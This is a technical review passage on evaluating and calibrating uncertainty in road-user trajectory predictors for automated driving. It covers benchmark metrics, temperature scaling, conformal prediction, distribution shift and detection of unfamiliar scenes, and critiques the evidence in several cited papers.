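Researchers usually compare predictors on public datasets with a few standard scores. Let $\hat{y}^k_t$ be the position in mode $k$ at time step $t$, $y_t$ the recorded position and $T$ the last step. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly adapted, the two most common scores are

$$\mathrm{minFDE} = \min_k \|\hat{y}^k_T - y_T\|, \qquad \mathrm{minADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat{y}^{k^*}_t - y_t\|,$$

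where $k^*$ is the mode that came closest to the recording.

| Score | What it measures | Role of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| minADE | Average distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted path | None |
| minFDE | The same distance at the end of the horizon only | None |
| Miss rate | Share of road users for whom no predicted path came close enough (2 m at the end, in the first Argoverse dataset) | None |
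| mAP | How many predicted paths are correct, and how many recorded paths they match, as a confidence threshold varies | Order only |
| Brier-minFDE | minFDE plus $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the closest path | Size, but only for the closest path |

Waymo's contest ranks entries by mean average precision (mAP). The calculation takes the predicted paths that score above a threshold, then finds what share of them match the recording and what share of the recorded paths they match. It repeats this for many thresholds and combines the results. It does this separately for each of the eight path shapes and averages over them, so turns count as much as straight driving, unlike in Uber's plot. But mAP does not measure calibration, because dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged.

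A network can also rank its predicted paths better than another network but have a less accurate closest path. On Waymo's validation data, ModeSeq, the network of Zhou and colleagues, scored higher on mAP than the earlier QCNet (0.451 against 0.445), but its closest path ended slightly further from the truth (1.07 m against 1.02 m).

Brier-minFDE goes further by using the size of a probability. In the driveway scenes, where cars pull out three times in ten, one predictor gave pulling out 30% and the other gave it 2%. They tie on the first three scores, and on these scenes alone they also tie on mAP, because both rank stopping first. With two modes whose probabilities sum to 1, the added term averages 0.21 for the calibrated predictor and 0.29 for the other. This difference affects the score as much as an 8 cm improvement in the end position.

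Leading entries do differ by this much. *IMR* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.06 over the previous best network in the contest on the newer Argoverse 2 dataset, using a version of this score for joint forecasts. The total alone does not show whether the improvement came from better paths or better probabilities.

With three or more modes, Brier-minFDE can give an overconfident predictor a better score than a calibrated one. Suppose a car in a driveway has a 50% chance of stopping, a 30% chance of turning into the near lane and a 20% chance of crossing to the far lane. A predictor that assigns these probabilities gets an average penalty of 0.400. One that assigns 61%, 36% and 3% gets a lower penalty of 0.387, even though it gives only a 3% probability to a manoeuvre that happens 20% of the time. The true Brier score avoids this flaw because it adds up the squared differences for all the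 modes, not only the one that came closest.

Another variant, p-minFDE, adds $-\ln p$ instead of $(1-p)^2$ but caps the penalty at its value for a chosen probability, for example 5%. A predictor that gave the actual outcome 4% then receives the same penalty as one that gave it 0.001%. The cap removes the incentive for accuracy at these low probabilities, which determine whether a planner can disregard a danger.

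Wang and colleagues found in their 2025 review that researchers rarely check whether a motion predictor's likelihoods or variances match real outcomes, partly because benchmarks do not reward them for it. They judge that current systems often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new, complex or interactive ones. *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting the paths of flying obstacles, similarly criticises research on road users for mostly judging probabilities only indirectly, by the error of the best predicted path or the diversity of the paths.

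### Why training can leave regions the wrong size

Developers commonly train Gaussian predictors by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the logarithmic score for positions. Apart from a constant, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^2.$$

In theory, this should produce calibrated regions. *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) explains that too wide a spread increases the first term and too narrow a spread increases the second. In one dimension, the two balance exactly when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. *AeroCast* cites the general theorem that NLL is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score.

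Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that, in practice, a network can often lower the loss more easily by improving the mean than by learning a meaningful covariance. They add that the loss's two terms conflict, so the network may favour one too heavily. They also argue that the loss encourages the network to push $d^2$ towards zero, although the $d^2$ of a correct forecast varies widely and averages 2.

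The last two points are weaker than they appear, because the theorem concerns the average over all possible scenes, whereas a network trains on a limited set. The opposition between the terms does produce the right width, since a network that lowered $d^2$ by widening its regions would increase the first term. But if the network has partly memorised its training tracks, its errors there might be 0.4 m, and it will learn a spread of 0.4 m. On new tracks the errors might be 0.6 m, which is 1.5 times the learned spread, the same factor that turned one miss in a million into one in 460.

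Another cause is that the errors may not be Gaussian. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained Social-LSTM, a pedestrian predictor, with NLL on recordings of four crowd scenes. On average, the region meant to contain 39% of true positions contained 54%, and the region meant to contain 99% contained 89%. The network was underconfident near the centre and overconfident further out, as one would expect if most errors are small and a few are very large. A single widening factor cannot correct both, because the inner regions must shrink and the outer ones must grow.

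### Rescaling after training

The simplest remedy leaves the network alone and corrects its output. In temperature scaling, the developer divides the raw mode scores $z_k$ by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them apart. The developer picks the value that gives the lowest NLL on recordings the network has not trained on. Changing $T$ does not affect the predicted paths or how a road user's modes rank by probability.

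For regions, the developer multiplies the covariance by a factor $\tau$. The best value is half the average $d^2$ on the held-out recordings. In the example with errors 1.5 times as wide as predicted, $d^2$ averages 4.5 instead of 2, so $\tau = 2.25$. If the errors are Gaussian, this corrects both the 95% region and the one-in-a-million region.

*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) applies this idea to pedestrians, with a separate factor for each point on the prediction horizon. Using separate factors makes sense because a predictor's confidence may be about right one second ahead and far too high four seconds ahead. The researchers set aside 10% of their data to fit the factors.

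Temperature scaling takes little compute, but it may improve calibration only slightly. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving predictor whose ECE fell from 0.043 to 0.038 after scaling. Temperature scaling also cannot fix the merge example, because the predictor gave all 10,000 cars the same 1% probability, and any temperature would change all of those probabilities to the same new value.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CCTR*, address this with temperatures that depend on the scene. They train a small extra network on the speeds, accelerations, gaps and number of cars nearby, together with overhead images of the scene. It outputs a separate temperature for each road user, coordinate and time step. About 13% of the temperatures were below 1, which narrowed those forecasts, while most of the others were widened. When training the predictor itself, the researchers also add a term that pulls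 the predicted variance towards the squared error.

They tested the method on Argoverse with five predictors and a three-second horizon. Before correction, one predictor's variances were unrelated to its errors. When the researchers sorted its forecasts into ten groups by variance, the correlation between a group's variance and its average error was −0.01. With their method it was 0.95, so a planner could use the variance to tell which forecasts to distrust.

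Their evidence that the untreated predictors were overconfident is less convincing. It rests on calibration curves that lie below the diagonal, but their formula counts a case at level $p$ only if the true position is at or below the $p$-quantile in both coordinates. If a forecast is perfectly calibrated and its two errors are independent, this happens with probability $p^2$, not $p$. Its curve would then also lie below the diagonal, with an average gap of 0.167 and a largest gap of 0.25. The five untreated predictors had average gaps of 0.149 to 0.157 and largest gaps of 0.220 to 0.224. If the researchers' code follows their formula, these numbers are compatible with good calibration, and the lower values they report after correction (about 0.13 on average) do not show an improvement.

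The planning results do not depend on that formula. Cao and colleagues passed the forecasts to a planner that treats an oval around each predicted position as occupied, and measured how far its path was from a human driver's. For one combination of predictor and planner, the distance fell from 8.6 without correction to 6.7 with a single temperature and 4.6 with scene-dependent temperatures. This suggests that the size of the ovals strongly affects the planned path. But a path close to the human's is not necessarily safe, and the researchers did not count collisions.

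### Training errors to follow the chi-squared law

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues would rather correct the network during training. If a correct forecast produces values of $d^2$ that follow the chi-squared law, they reason, the training objective can demand this directly. At each time step, their method computes $d^2$ for all the pedestrians in view and estimates the distribution of these values. It uses a smooth estimate because training needs to know how a slight change in each forecast would alter the loss. The loss is

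$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl|\hat{F}(c_j) - \bigl(1 - e^{-c_j/2}\bigr)\Bigr| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\mu_i - x_i|.$$

Here $\hat{F}(c_j)$ is the estimated share of pedestrians with $d^2$ below $c_j$, and $1 - e^{-c_j/2}$ is the share expected under the chi-squared distribution. The last term keeps the predicted means close to the true positions, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A loss from earlier work, which adds a penalty on $d^2$ to NLL, made the regions much too large. The region meant to contain 39% of positions contained 74% on average.

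The researchers tested the new loss on four network designs in each of the four crowd scenes. They measured calibration as the average gap between intended and actual coverage over 100 levels. The gap shrank in 15 of the 16 combinations. For Social-LSTM, it fell on average from 12 percentage points to 7.

The improvement was less complete for the outermost regions, which matter most for safety. With the new loss, regions that should have excluded 1% of true positions excluded between 4% and 12%, depending on the network design. A training objective that averages over all levels puts little weight on accuracy in the last percent.

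As in the merge example, a low loss can also hide miscalibration within groups. The loss compares the pooled errors of everyone in view with the chi-squared distribution, so regions that are too small for people who change direction can offset regions that are too large for people who walk straight on.

To test whether better calibration helps a planner, the researchers had a simulated robot cross the recorded crowds to a goal on the other side. They ran 268 scenarios, with four routes through each stretch of recording. Of these, 44 were in the ETH scene, 64 in HOTEL, 52 in UNIV and 108 in ZARA. The planner had to keep a minimum distance from each predicted position and hold the estimated collision probability below a limit. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone or getting stuck.

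The success rate rose in ten of the 16 combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The largest gains were 14 percentage points, for one network in ETH (77% to 91%) and another in UNIV (71% to 85%). In HOTEL, three of the four networks did slightly worse. Across all scenarios and networks, success rose from about 83% to 86%, and collisions fell from about 16% to 13%. There were so few scenarios that many of the individual changes amount to one or two runs; a fall from 91% to 89% in HOTEL, for example, is a difference of one scenario.

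However, the robot also took longer in 13 of the 16 combinations, and about 14% longer on average when scenes are weighted by their number of scenarios. In ZARA, it took more than a third longer with two of the networks. The researchers explain that with larger regions the robot waits or takes a detour where it would previously have squeezed through. The benefit could therefore have come from better calibration or just from more caution. A third version, with the standard regions enlarged by a fixed factor, could have shown which, but the planning test did not include one.

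Several differences limit how far these results apply to roads. The robot has a radius of 20 cm and a top speed of 3 m/s, so it can stop or sidestep in a space where a car at 20 m/s cannot. The recorded pedestrians do not react to it, whereas a driver in a driveway may respond to the approaching car. The loss also assumes one Gaussian per person. Predicting a car that may either stop or pull out requires at least two, and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work.

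Calibration worsened even when a predictor was moved from one crowd to another. One of the networks, trained with the new loss on three scenes and tested on the fourth, had an average coverage gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 6 when training and test data came from the same scene. The gap with NLL was larger, at 20 points. Road networks vary far more than four pedestrian scenes, so a developer cannot assume that a predictor calibrated in one city will be calibrated in the next.

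The test's threshold, $-2\ln\delta$, holds for any two-dimensional Gaussian forecast, whether of a car or a pedestrian, so a developer can count misses on road recordings without adopting the new loss. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* models both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on motorway data. It then uses past errors to resize the resulting regions, a method known as conformal prediction, rather than relying on the unadjusted regions to reach their stated coverage.

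## Conformal prediction: regions with a stated hit rate

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region from a predictor's past errors, without assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other known distribution. It works with any network, although a poor network gets large regions. The cases used to set the size must resemble the cases on the road, and much recent research concerns what to do when they don't.

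### Sorting past errors

Developers mostly use split conformal prediction, which takes its name from splitting the recordings into one part for training and another for calibration. Suppose the calibration part contains 999 forecasts of a car's position three seconds ahead, each from a different encounter, and the developer accepts a miss probability δ of 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer trains the network on the other recordings and then leaves it unchanged.
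2. For each of the 999 forecasts, the developer measures the error, which is the distance between the predicted and the true position.
3. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th as the radius.
4. On the road, the software draws a circle with this radius around each new predicted position.

With $n$ calibration forecasts, the rank to take is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

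where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th error is 2.4 m, every circle has a radius of 2.4 m.

The same steps work with other measures of error. Dividing each distance by the network's predicted spread gives larger regions where the predicted uncertainty is higher. For a forecast with several modes, the developer can use the distance to the closest mode, and the region then consists of circles of the same radius around every mode. A mode with a probability of 2% therefore gets as large a circle as one with 60%.

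The proof that the circles contain 95% of true positions assumes only exchangeability, which means that the 999 old cases and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Independent encounters from the same traffic satisfy this. If all 1,000 errors are ranked from smallest to largest and no two are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest. If it is, at most 949 old errors are smaller, so it is below the 950th smallest old error, which is the circle's radius, and the true position lies inside the circle. Otherwise, the true position lies outside. Coverage is therefore exactly 95% without ties, and ties can only raise it.

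The same argument shows how small δ can be. At δ = 0.001, the rank is 999 and the radius is the largest error in the set. Any smaller δ gives a rank of 1,000, but the set has only 999 errors, so the formula in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the radius to infinity. The new error has a one in 1,000 chance of being the largest of all, and the data put no limit on how much larger it might be. A finite region with a miss probability of one in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration cases.

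Conformal prediction can produce a 95% region without a large spare dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* used 5% of its data for calibration, which was 685 cases from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. On 2,747 other cases, the regions from two versions of the network contained 95.4% and 95.7% of true positions. But 685 cases cannot support a miss probability below one in 686, so the very small probabilities that matter most for safety do require larger datasets.

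Conformal prediction leaves the predicted positions unchanged, so if a network wrongly predicts that a car will stop, that error remains. Another objection is therefore that the method enlarges regions without improving the forecast, but a better forecast does get a smaller region at the same coverage. In the highD test, averaging five networks gave a smaller average error than averaging repeated runs of a single network with random parts switched off (0.44 m against 0.54 m), and it also gave narrower regions (2.11 m against 2.61 m).

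Conformal prediction can also give smaller regions than the Gaussian formula. The paper reports that coverage rose from 62.0% and 67.5% as the regions widened from 1.57 m and 2.24 m. Its calibration plot shows the raw forecasts close to their stated coverage near 95%, so these starting values probably belong to ellipses of one standard deviation, which should contain only 39% of positions. If so, the conformal ellipses were narrower than the Gaussian formula's 95% ellipses.

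### What the 95% is an average of

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but any one set may by chance contain few large errors. Binny and Dixit give the standard formula for how coverage varies between sets. With 999 cases and δ = 5%, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 950 and 50, so it exceeds 93% for about 99 sets in 100. The result is much less stable at δ = 0.1%, where a single error determines the radius and about one set in twenty produces a region that misses more than three times as often as stated.

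The guarantee averages over situations, as the calibration figures in the merge example do. If 5% of cars cut in, the regions could miss every cut-in and still have 95% coverage.

The towed pickup in Phoenix could have been such a miss, because 999 ordinary encounters would probably have included nothing like it. Misses can also cluster, as the second collision there suggests. Even if the probability of a miss is 5% across all encounters, it can be higher for a second car where the first has just had one.

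### Each time step or the whole path

A planner has to avoid the other car throughout the horizon, so a region for one moment is of limited use. The highD researchers calibrated each time step separately, so their 95% hit rate applies to each step individually. If the other car leaves its region at even one step, the result may be a collision.

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of at least one miss along the path. If the region at each of $k$ steps has a miss probability of $\delta$, that probability is at most $k\delta$. For a forecast with 16 positions and a 5% miss probability at each, the bound is 80%. The true value is between 5% and 80%, and usually well below 80%, because a car outside its region at one step is often still outside at the next.

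The developer could divide the 5% among the steps, allowing about 0.3% at each, but this usually gives regions larger than necessary. A better method gives each path a single score, its largest error relative to the usual size of errors at that step:

$$R = \max_{t=1,\dots,T} \frac{\|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the true position, $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position, and $\sigma_t$ is a scale that the developer fixes beforehand from the training data. Without the scale, the last steps would dominate the score because errors grow with time. The developer sets $q$ to the 950th smallest of the 999 scores, and the region at step $t$ has radius $q\sigma_t$. The same proof applies because a path stays inside all its regions exactly when its score is at most $q$.

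In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) built a planner on regions of this kind, with 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 5%. Their network predicts a vehicle's motion from overhead images and a proposed series of steering and speed commands. In 288 simulated parking trials, the vehicle never hit anything, left the permitted area or jackknifed, though this result is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. When the researchers kept the safety check but removed the conformal margin, some trials became unsafe, and success with a tractor and trailer fell from 82% to 73%.

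These regions cover the parking vehicle's own motion among stationary obstacles. The score would work just as well for another driver's path, but the trials did not test that.

They do illustrate a difficulty for any planner that compares options. The planner examined 160 to 640 candidate plans at a time, and the guarantee does not hold for all of them at once. If each of 200 candidates has a 5% chance of leaving its region, about ten would be expected to do so. A prediction error can make a plan look safer or faster than it is, so a search for the best plan may favour those ten. Kim and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Those cases came from recorded manoeuvres by experts and other controllers, not from plans selected by such a search.

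### Separate regions for different kinds of scene

A developer who wants 95% coverage at junctions can calibrate on junctions alone, and the guarantee then applies to that class of scene. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this for four classes of scene in nuPlan, a dataset with more than 1,300 hours of real driving. They measured errors along and across the lane over eight seconds and aimed to cover the whole path. Their method also models how errors at different steps occur together, which avoids the unnecessarily wide regions that come from dividing δ equally among the steps.

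| Class of scene | Coverage, 90% target | Average area | Coverage, 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,312 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |

Shu and colleagues call the last class "roundabout", but they assembled it from scenes that nuPlan labels as pick-up and drop-off areas.

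The areas differ so much between classes that a single size for all scenes would be far too large for normal driving or far too small for intersections. But the intersection regions are hardly usable. They average 1,312 m² per mode, the area of a circle with a radius of about 20 m. That is larger than many junctions, and a planner that had to keep out of such a region could not cross. Shu and colleagues count a hit if the region around any one mode contains the whole path, so the planner would have to avoid the regions around all the modes to benefit from the stated coverage.

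Lane changes, the class closest to a cut-in, fell short of both targets. The shortfall may be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the paper does not give the number of test cases in each class. It may also be partly because the researchers measured errors differently in calibration and testing, although the rank argument requires the same score in both. In calibration, they took the smallest error among the modes separately for each direction and time step, so one mode could supply the best position along the lane and another the best position across it. In the test, a single mode had to fit in both directions at every time step, which is harder.

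A further drawback of classes based on manoeuvres is that the software cannot identify another driver's lane change early enough for the lane-change region to be of much use in anticipating it. It can select the junction region in advance, however, because it can detect that the car is approaching a junction.

Finer classes also need more data. If a developer divides 999 cases equally among 20 kinds of junction, each kind gets about 50. That is enough for a finite region at 95%, which needs at least 19 cases, but not at 99%, which needs at least 99. A developer cannot give each individual scene its own class, because most exact combinations of road, traffic and drivers never recur, so there are no past errors to sort.

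### Allowing for a change in conditions

Exchangeability fails when the errors on the road differ systematically from those in the calibration set. Heavier traffic, a new city or a software update can cause this. A new release introduced the fault behind Cruise's collision with a bus, so calibrating on the previous release would not have revealed it.

One response is to enlarge the regions in advance. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, add a margin to the usual radius $C$:

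$$C^{\mathrm{rob}} = C + \Delta(r).$$

Here $r$ is an upper limit on the distance between the error distributions in calibration and on the road. In their experiments, this distance is the furthest that any error has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so the margin added to the radius is $r$ itself. For example, if no error grows by more than 0.5 m, enlarging a radius of 2.4 m to 2.9 m preserves the stated coverage.

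The difficulty is finding $r$. Rahaman and colleagues either estimate it from a few recordings made under the new conditions or calculate a bound that also depends on such recordings. For conditions with no recordings, they use data from the most similar known conditions. A developer therefore needs to know something about the change before bounding it. If $r$ comes from a milder change than the one that occurs, the guarantee does not hold.

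To keep the margin small, Rahaman and colleagues train a second network to generate artificial forecast errors that suit the current conditions. The software measures an observable quantity, such as traffic density, generates 500 to 1,000 errors to match, and calculates the radius from them. In their tests, the quantity was how fast the other vehicles moved sideways. Generating the errors and calculating the radius took less than half a second per planning step on a desktop computer, but a car at 20 m/s travels up to 10 m in that time.

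Artificial errors also reduce the need for spare recordings, but they do not remove the limit on rare events. Even if a developer generates a million artificial errors, they are unlikely to include a kind that was missing from the generator's training data.

The tests used ORCA, a simulator in which agents steer around one another by fixed rules. The controlled car shared a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles, whose movements differed progressively across ten environments. When the car followed a plan fixed at the start, regions built from the original calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and regions built from artificial errors without the margin still led to some. With the margin, coverage met the 90% target and the car was almost always safe in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision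 rate is not evidence that the regions meet the coverage target.

Adaptive methods, which Liang and colleagues use for short-range planning, instead adjust the region during the drive, enlarging it after misses and shrinking it after hits. These methods do not need exchangeability, but Rahaman and colleagues point out that they control only the average hit rate over time. A car that has spent an hour in quiet traffic could therefore arrive at a difficult junction with its smallest regions.

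### When the car's own driving changes the data

Using the regions can invalidate them, because they can change how the automated car drives, and other drivers react to it. For example, a driver waiting in a driveway may pull out when the car slows down. If the developer calibrates on recordings in which the car held its speed, the prediction errors are small. The resulting regions then make the planner slow down, more drivers pull out, and the errors grow. Recalibrating on new recordings would give a larger radius, but the planner would then drive differently again. Rahaman and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

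Two papers from November 2025 address this problem by recalibrating repeatedly. Binny and Dixit start with a planner that has no regions. In each round, they run the current planner, collect the errors and calculate a new radius. They then move most of the way from the old radius to the new one, and stop when the radius hardly changes.

They prove that the rounds converge if the feedback is weak enough. Suppose that enlarging the radius by 1 m changes the other drivers' behaviour so that the next calibration adds another 0.5 m. If the changes keep halving, the radius settles. If each change instead caused a larger one, the radius might never settle. The coverage guarantee applies only once the radius has settled.

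In simulated tests of the method, two or three vehicles crossed a circular area and reacted to one another. Only one vehicle used the regions in the two-vehicle trials, but all three did in the three-vehicle trials. A trial succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and without a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | Collisions | Success |
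|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the regions far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three. This is probably because, with two, the cautious vehicle kept out of the way, so the other could drive almost straight and was easier to predict. With three cautious vehicles, each swerved to avoid the others, and their average deviation from the direct path roughly tripled.

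Repeated calibration brought the miss rates much closer to the targets. But with two vehicles, collisions rose from none in 200 trials to one without retraining and three with it, because smaller regions leave less room. With three vehicles and no retraining, misses stayed slightly above the target. The radius had not settled either, since it began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point.

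Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want the guarantee to hold in every round. They begin with a radius known to be large enough. After round $j$, they calculate the radius $q_j$ that the latest errors require and add the most that the other road users could deviate in response to the next change of plan. Let κ be the largest distance by which their paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. When the latest errors allow a smaller radius than the current $r_j$, the next one is

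$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

With a current radius of 2 m, a required radius of 1 m and κ = 0.2, the next radius is 1.17 m. The extra 17 cm covers the reaction to the planner's less cautious driving. The proof that each round is safe requires κ < 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3.

In the first simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction that the predictor ignored. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target coverage was 90%. With the added allowance, the radius shrank to about 0.78 m and coverage stayed on target. Recalibrating without the allowance reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds, but it later recovered. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 m, and coverage fell to almost zero.

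The second simulation, with six small drones, is weaker evidence. The researchers set κ to 0.6, outside the range for which they prove convergence. The radius still shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, and coverage stayed above 90%. But no drone collided under any method, including the one that calibrates only once. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the controlled drone changed its plan.

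Human drivers may not satisfy the assumption behind κ, which is that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in what each road user does. A driver in a driveway may wait if the gap is 4.9 seconds and pull out if it is 5.1, so a slight change in the car's speed can change the driver's path by many metres. Binny and Dixit's condition is easier to meet because it concerns the whole population of drivers. If different drivers accept different gaps, a small change in speed changes only a few drivers' decisions. The overall feedback may still be too strong for the radius to settle, and neither paper measures that feedback in real traffic.

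Repeated calibration would also be slow on real roads. If a fleet passes a waiting car at one driveway ten times a day, a round of 1,000 encounters takes 100 days. The developer could finish sooner by pooling many driveways, but the coverage would then be an average over all of them.

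## Detecting situations the predictor was not trained for

Calibrated probabilities and conformal regions are reliable only while road conditions resemble the data used to train and calibrate the predictor, so the car needs to detect when they no longer do. Its software can check the predictor for signs of epistemic uncertainty as soon as a forecast is available. It can also compare earlier forecasts with what road users then did, which takes longer but does not depend on the predictor's own confidence.

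### Signs inside the predictor

Disagreement among several separately trained networks, called an ensemble, signals epistemic uncertainty. Training makes the networks' forecasts more similar for common scenes, but does not make them agree on scenes unlike any in the recordings. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average divergence of the networks' forecasts from their combined forecast equals the epistemic part of the entropy formula given earlier.

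Li and colleagues trained seven networks on INTERACTION, a set of drone recordings of junctions, roundabouts and merges. All seven predicted that one vehicle might turn left or carry on. That uncertainty was aleatoric, because the recordings did not show the vehicle's indicators. The networks' forecasts differed most for fast vehicles approaching a point where the road split, a layout missing from the training data, and some of the predicted paths left the road.

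About 30% of the 22,644 test cases came from new locations, and most of these had low epistemic uncertainty. That low uncertainty may be justified, because a network can also predict well at a new location. One network's six predictions all missed the final position in 6.9% of cases at new locations, against 2.0% at known ones. The dangerous cases are the misses on which the networks agreed, but Li and colleagues could not count these because the dataset's organisers withhold the test outcomes.

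Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. The software runs the network several times on the same scene, each time switching off a random subset of its internal units, and treats the spread of the outputs as disagreement. This saves memory, but each sample requires another run of the network.

Other methods need only one run. A latent-density method fits a distribution to the encoder's vectors for the training scenes, and flags a new scene if its vector lies where there are few training vectors. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence alongside its probabilities. It might give a 50% probability of pulling out based on evidence worth 1,000 cases, or based on evidence worth only two, which would signal high epistemic uncertainty. But the amount of evidence is also a learned output, and ordinary training scenes cannot teach the network what to output for scenes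 unlike them. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) points out that Prior Networks, a closely related design, need examples of shifted data during training.

A developer can also train a second network to estimate the predictor's error. Shao, Li and Wang (2023) built one in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*. It takes the predictor's internal features and predicted path, and estimates how far off the path will be at each half-second up to three seconds ahead. The predictor stays unchanged. To test the estimates, they discarded the forecasts with the largest estimated errors and measured the average error of the rest. A score of 0 means this worked no better than discarding forecasts at random, and 1 means the estimates ranked the errors perfectly.

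For the final position, the second network scored 0.91 on new recordings from the junction where it was trained, and an ensemble of five scored 0.86. At a junction in Bulgaria, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.70. The predictor's average error after three seconds was 1.37 m there, up from 0.58 m, so the warnings became less reliable where forecasts were worse. At the first junction, the warnings were also less reliable for pedestrians (0.77) than for small vehicles (0.90). Since the score measures only the ranking, the second network could underestimate every error at a new junction and still score well. This is plausible because it was apparently trained on errors from the predictor's training recordings, where errors tend to be small.

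The second network is much faster to run. Shao and colleagues measured 10.7 ms per frame for the predictor and the second network together, against about 37 ms for either the ensemble or five dropout samples. A car at 20 m/s travels only half a metre in the 26 ms difference. The extra processor time matters more, because other parts of the system need the processor too and a production predictor may be far larger than these research networks. Latent-density and evidential methods should add little computation to each run.

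### Tests in new places

*Shifts* provides a much larger test, with 600,000 ten-second scenes. The automated cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded them in six locations, three seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather. Malinin and colleagues trained predictors on dry-weather scenes from Moscow, then tested them on similar scenes and on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some with rain or snow. An ensemble of five predictors had an average error, weighted by its confidence in each path, of 1.03 m on the similar scenes and 1.30 m on the others.

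Retention curves were used to test whether high uncertainty pointed to bad forecasts. In this test, a hypothetical expert who knows the true outcomes replaces the most uncertain forecasts. The curve plots the remaining error against the share of the network's forecasts that are kept, so a smaller area under it is better. The average error over all the test scenes was 1.08 m, so replacing forecasts at random would give an area of 0.54. Using the ensemble's uncertainty gave 0.26, which means many of the large errors were in forecasts with high uncertainty.

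But the same uncertainty barely distinguished familiar scenes from shifted ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The ensemble reached 52%, and chance is 50%. Malinin and colleagues suspect that aleatoric uncertainty was high everywhere and hid the difference. This is plausible because their score came from the likelihood of the predicted paths and did not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

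These two results are compatible because a car driving straight on in Tel Aviv may be easier to predict than a busy junction in Moscow. The low AUROC matters less than it seems, since finding the errors is more important for safety than recognising the city. However, a score that mostly reflects how difficult a scene is will miss unfamiliar scenes that seem easy.

Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, tried to make uncertainty follow the error more closely during training. They class each forecast as accurate or inaccurate, and as certain or uncertain. Their additional loss is

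$$L = -\ln \frac{n_{\text{accurate, certain}} + n_{\text{inaccurate, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}},$$

with smooth approximations in place of the counts. If 80 of 100 forecasts fall into the two desirable groups, the loss is 0.22. Adding it to two predictors on *Shifts* improved the correlation between uncertainty and error by 17% and 19%, and reduced the average error by 1.7% and 4.7%. But the loss treats a needless warning much like a confident error, which is more dangerous. It also learns only from the training scenes, so it cannot directly teach a network to be uncertain about anything outside them.

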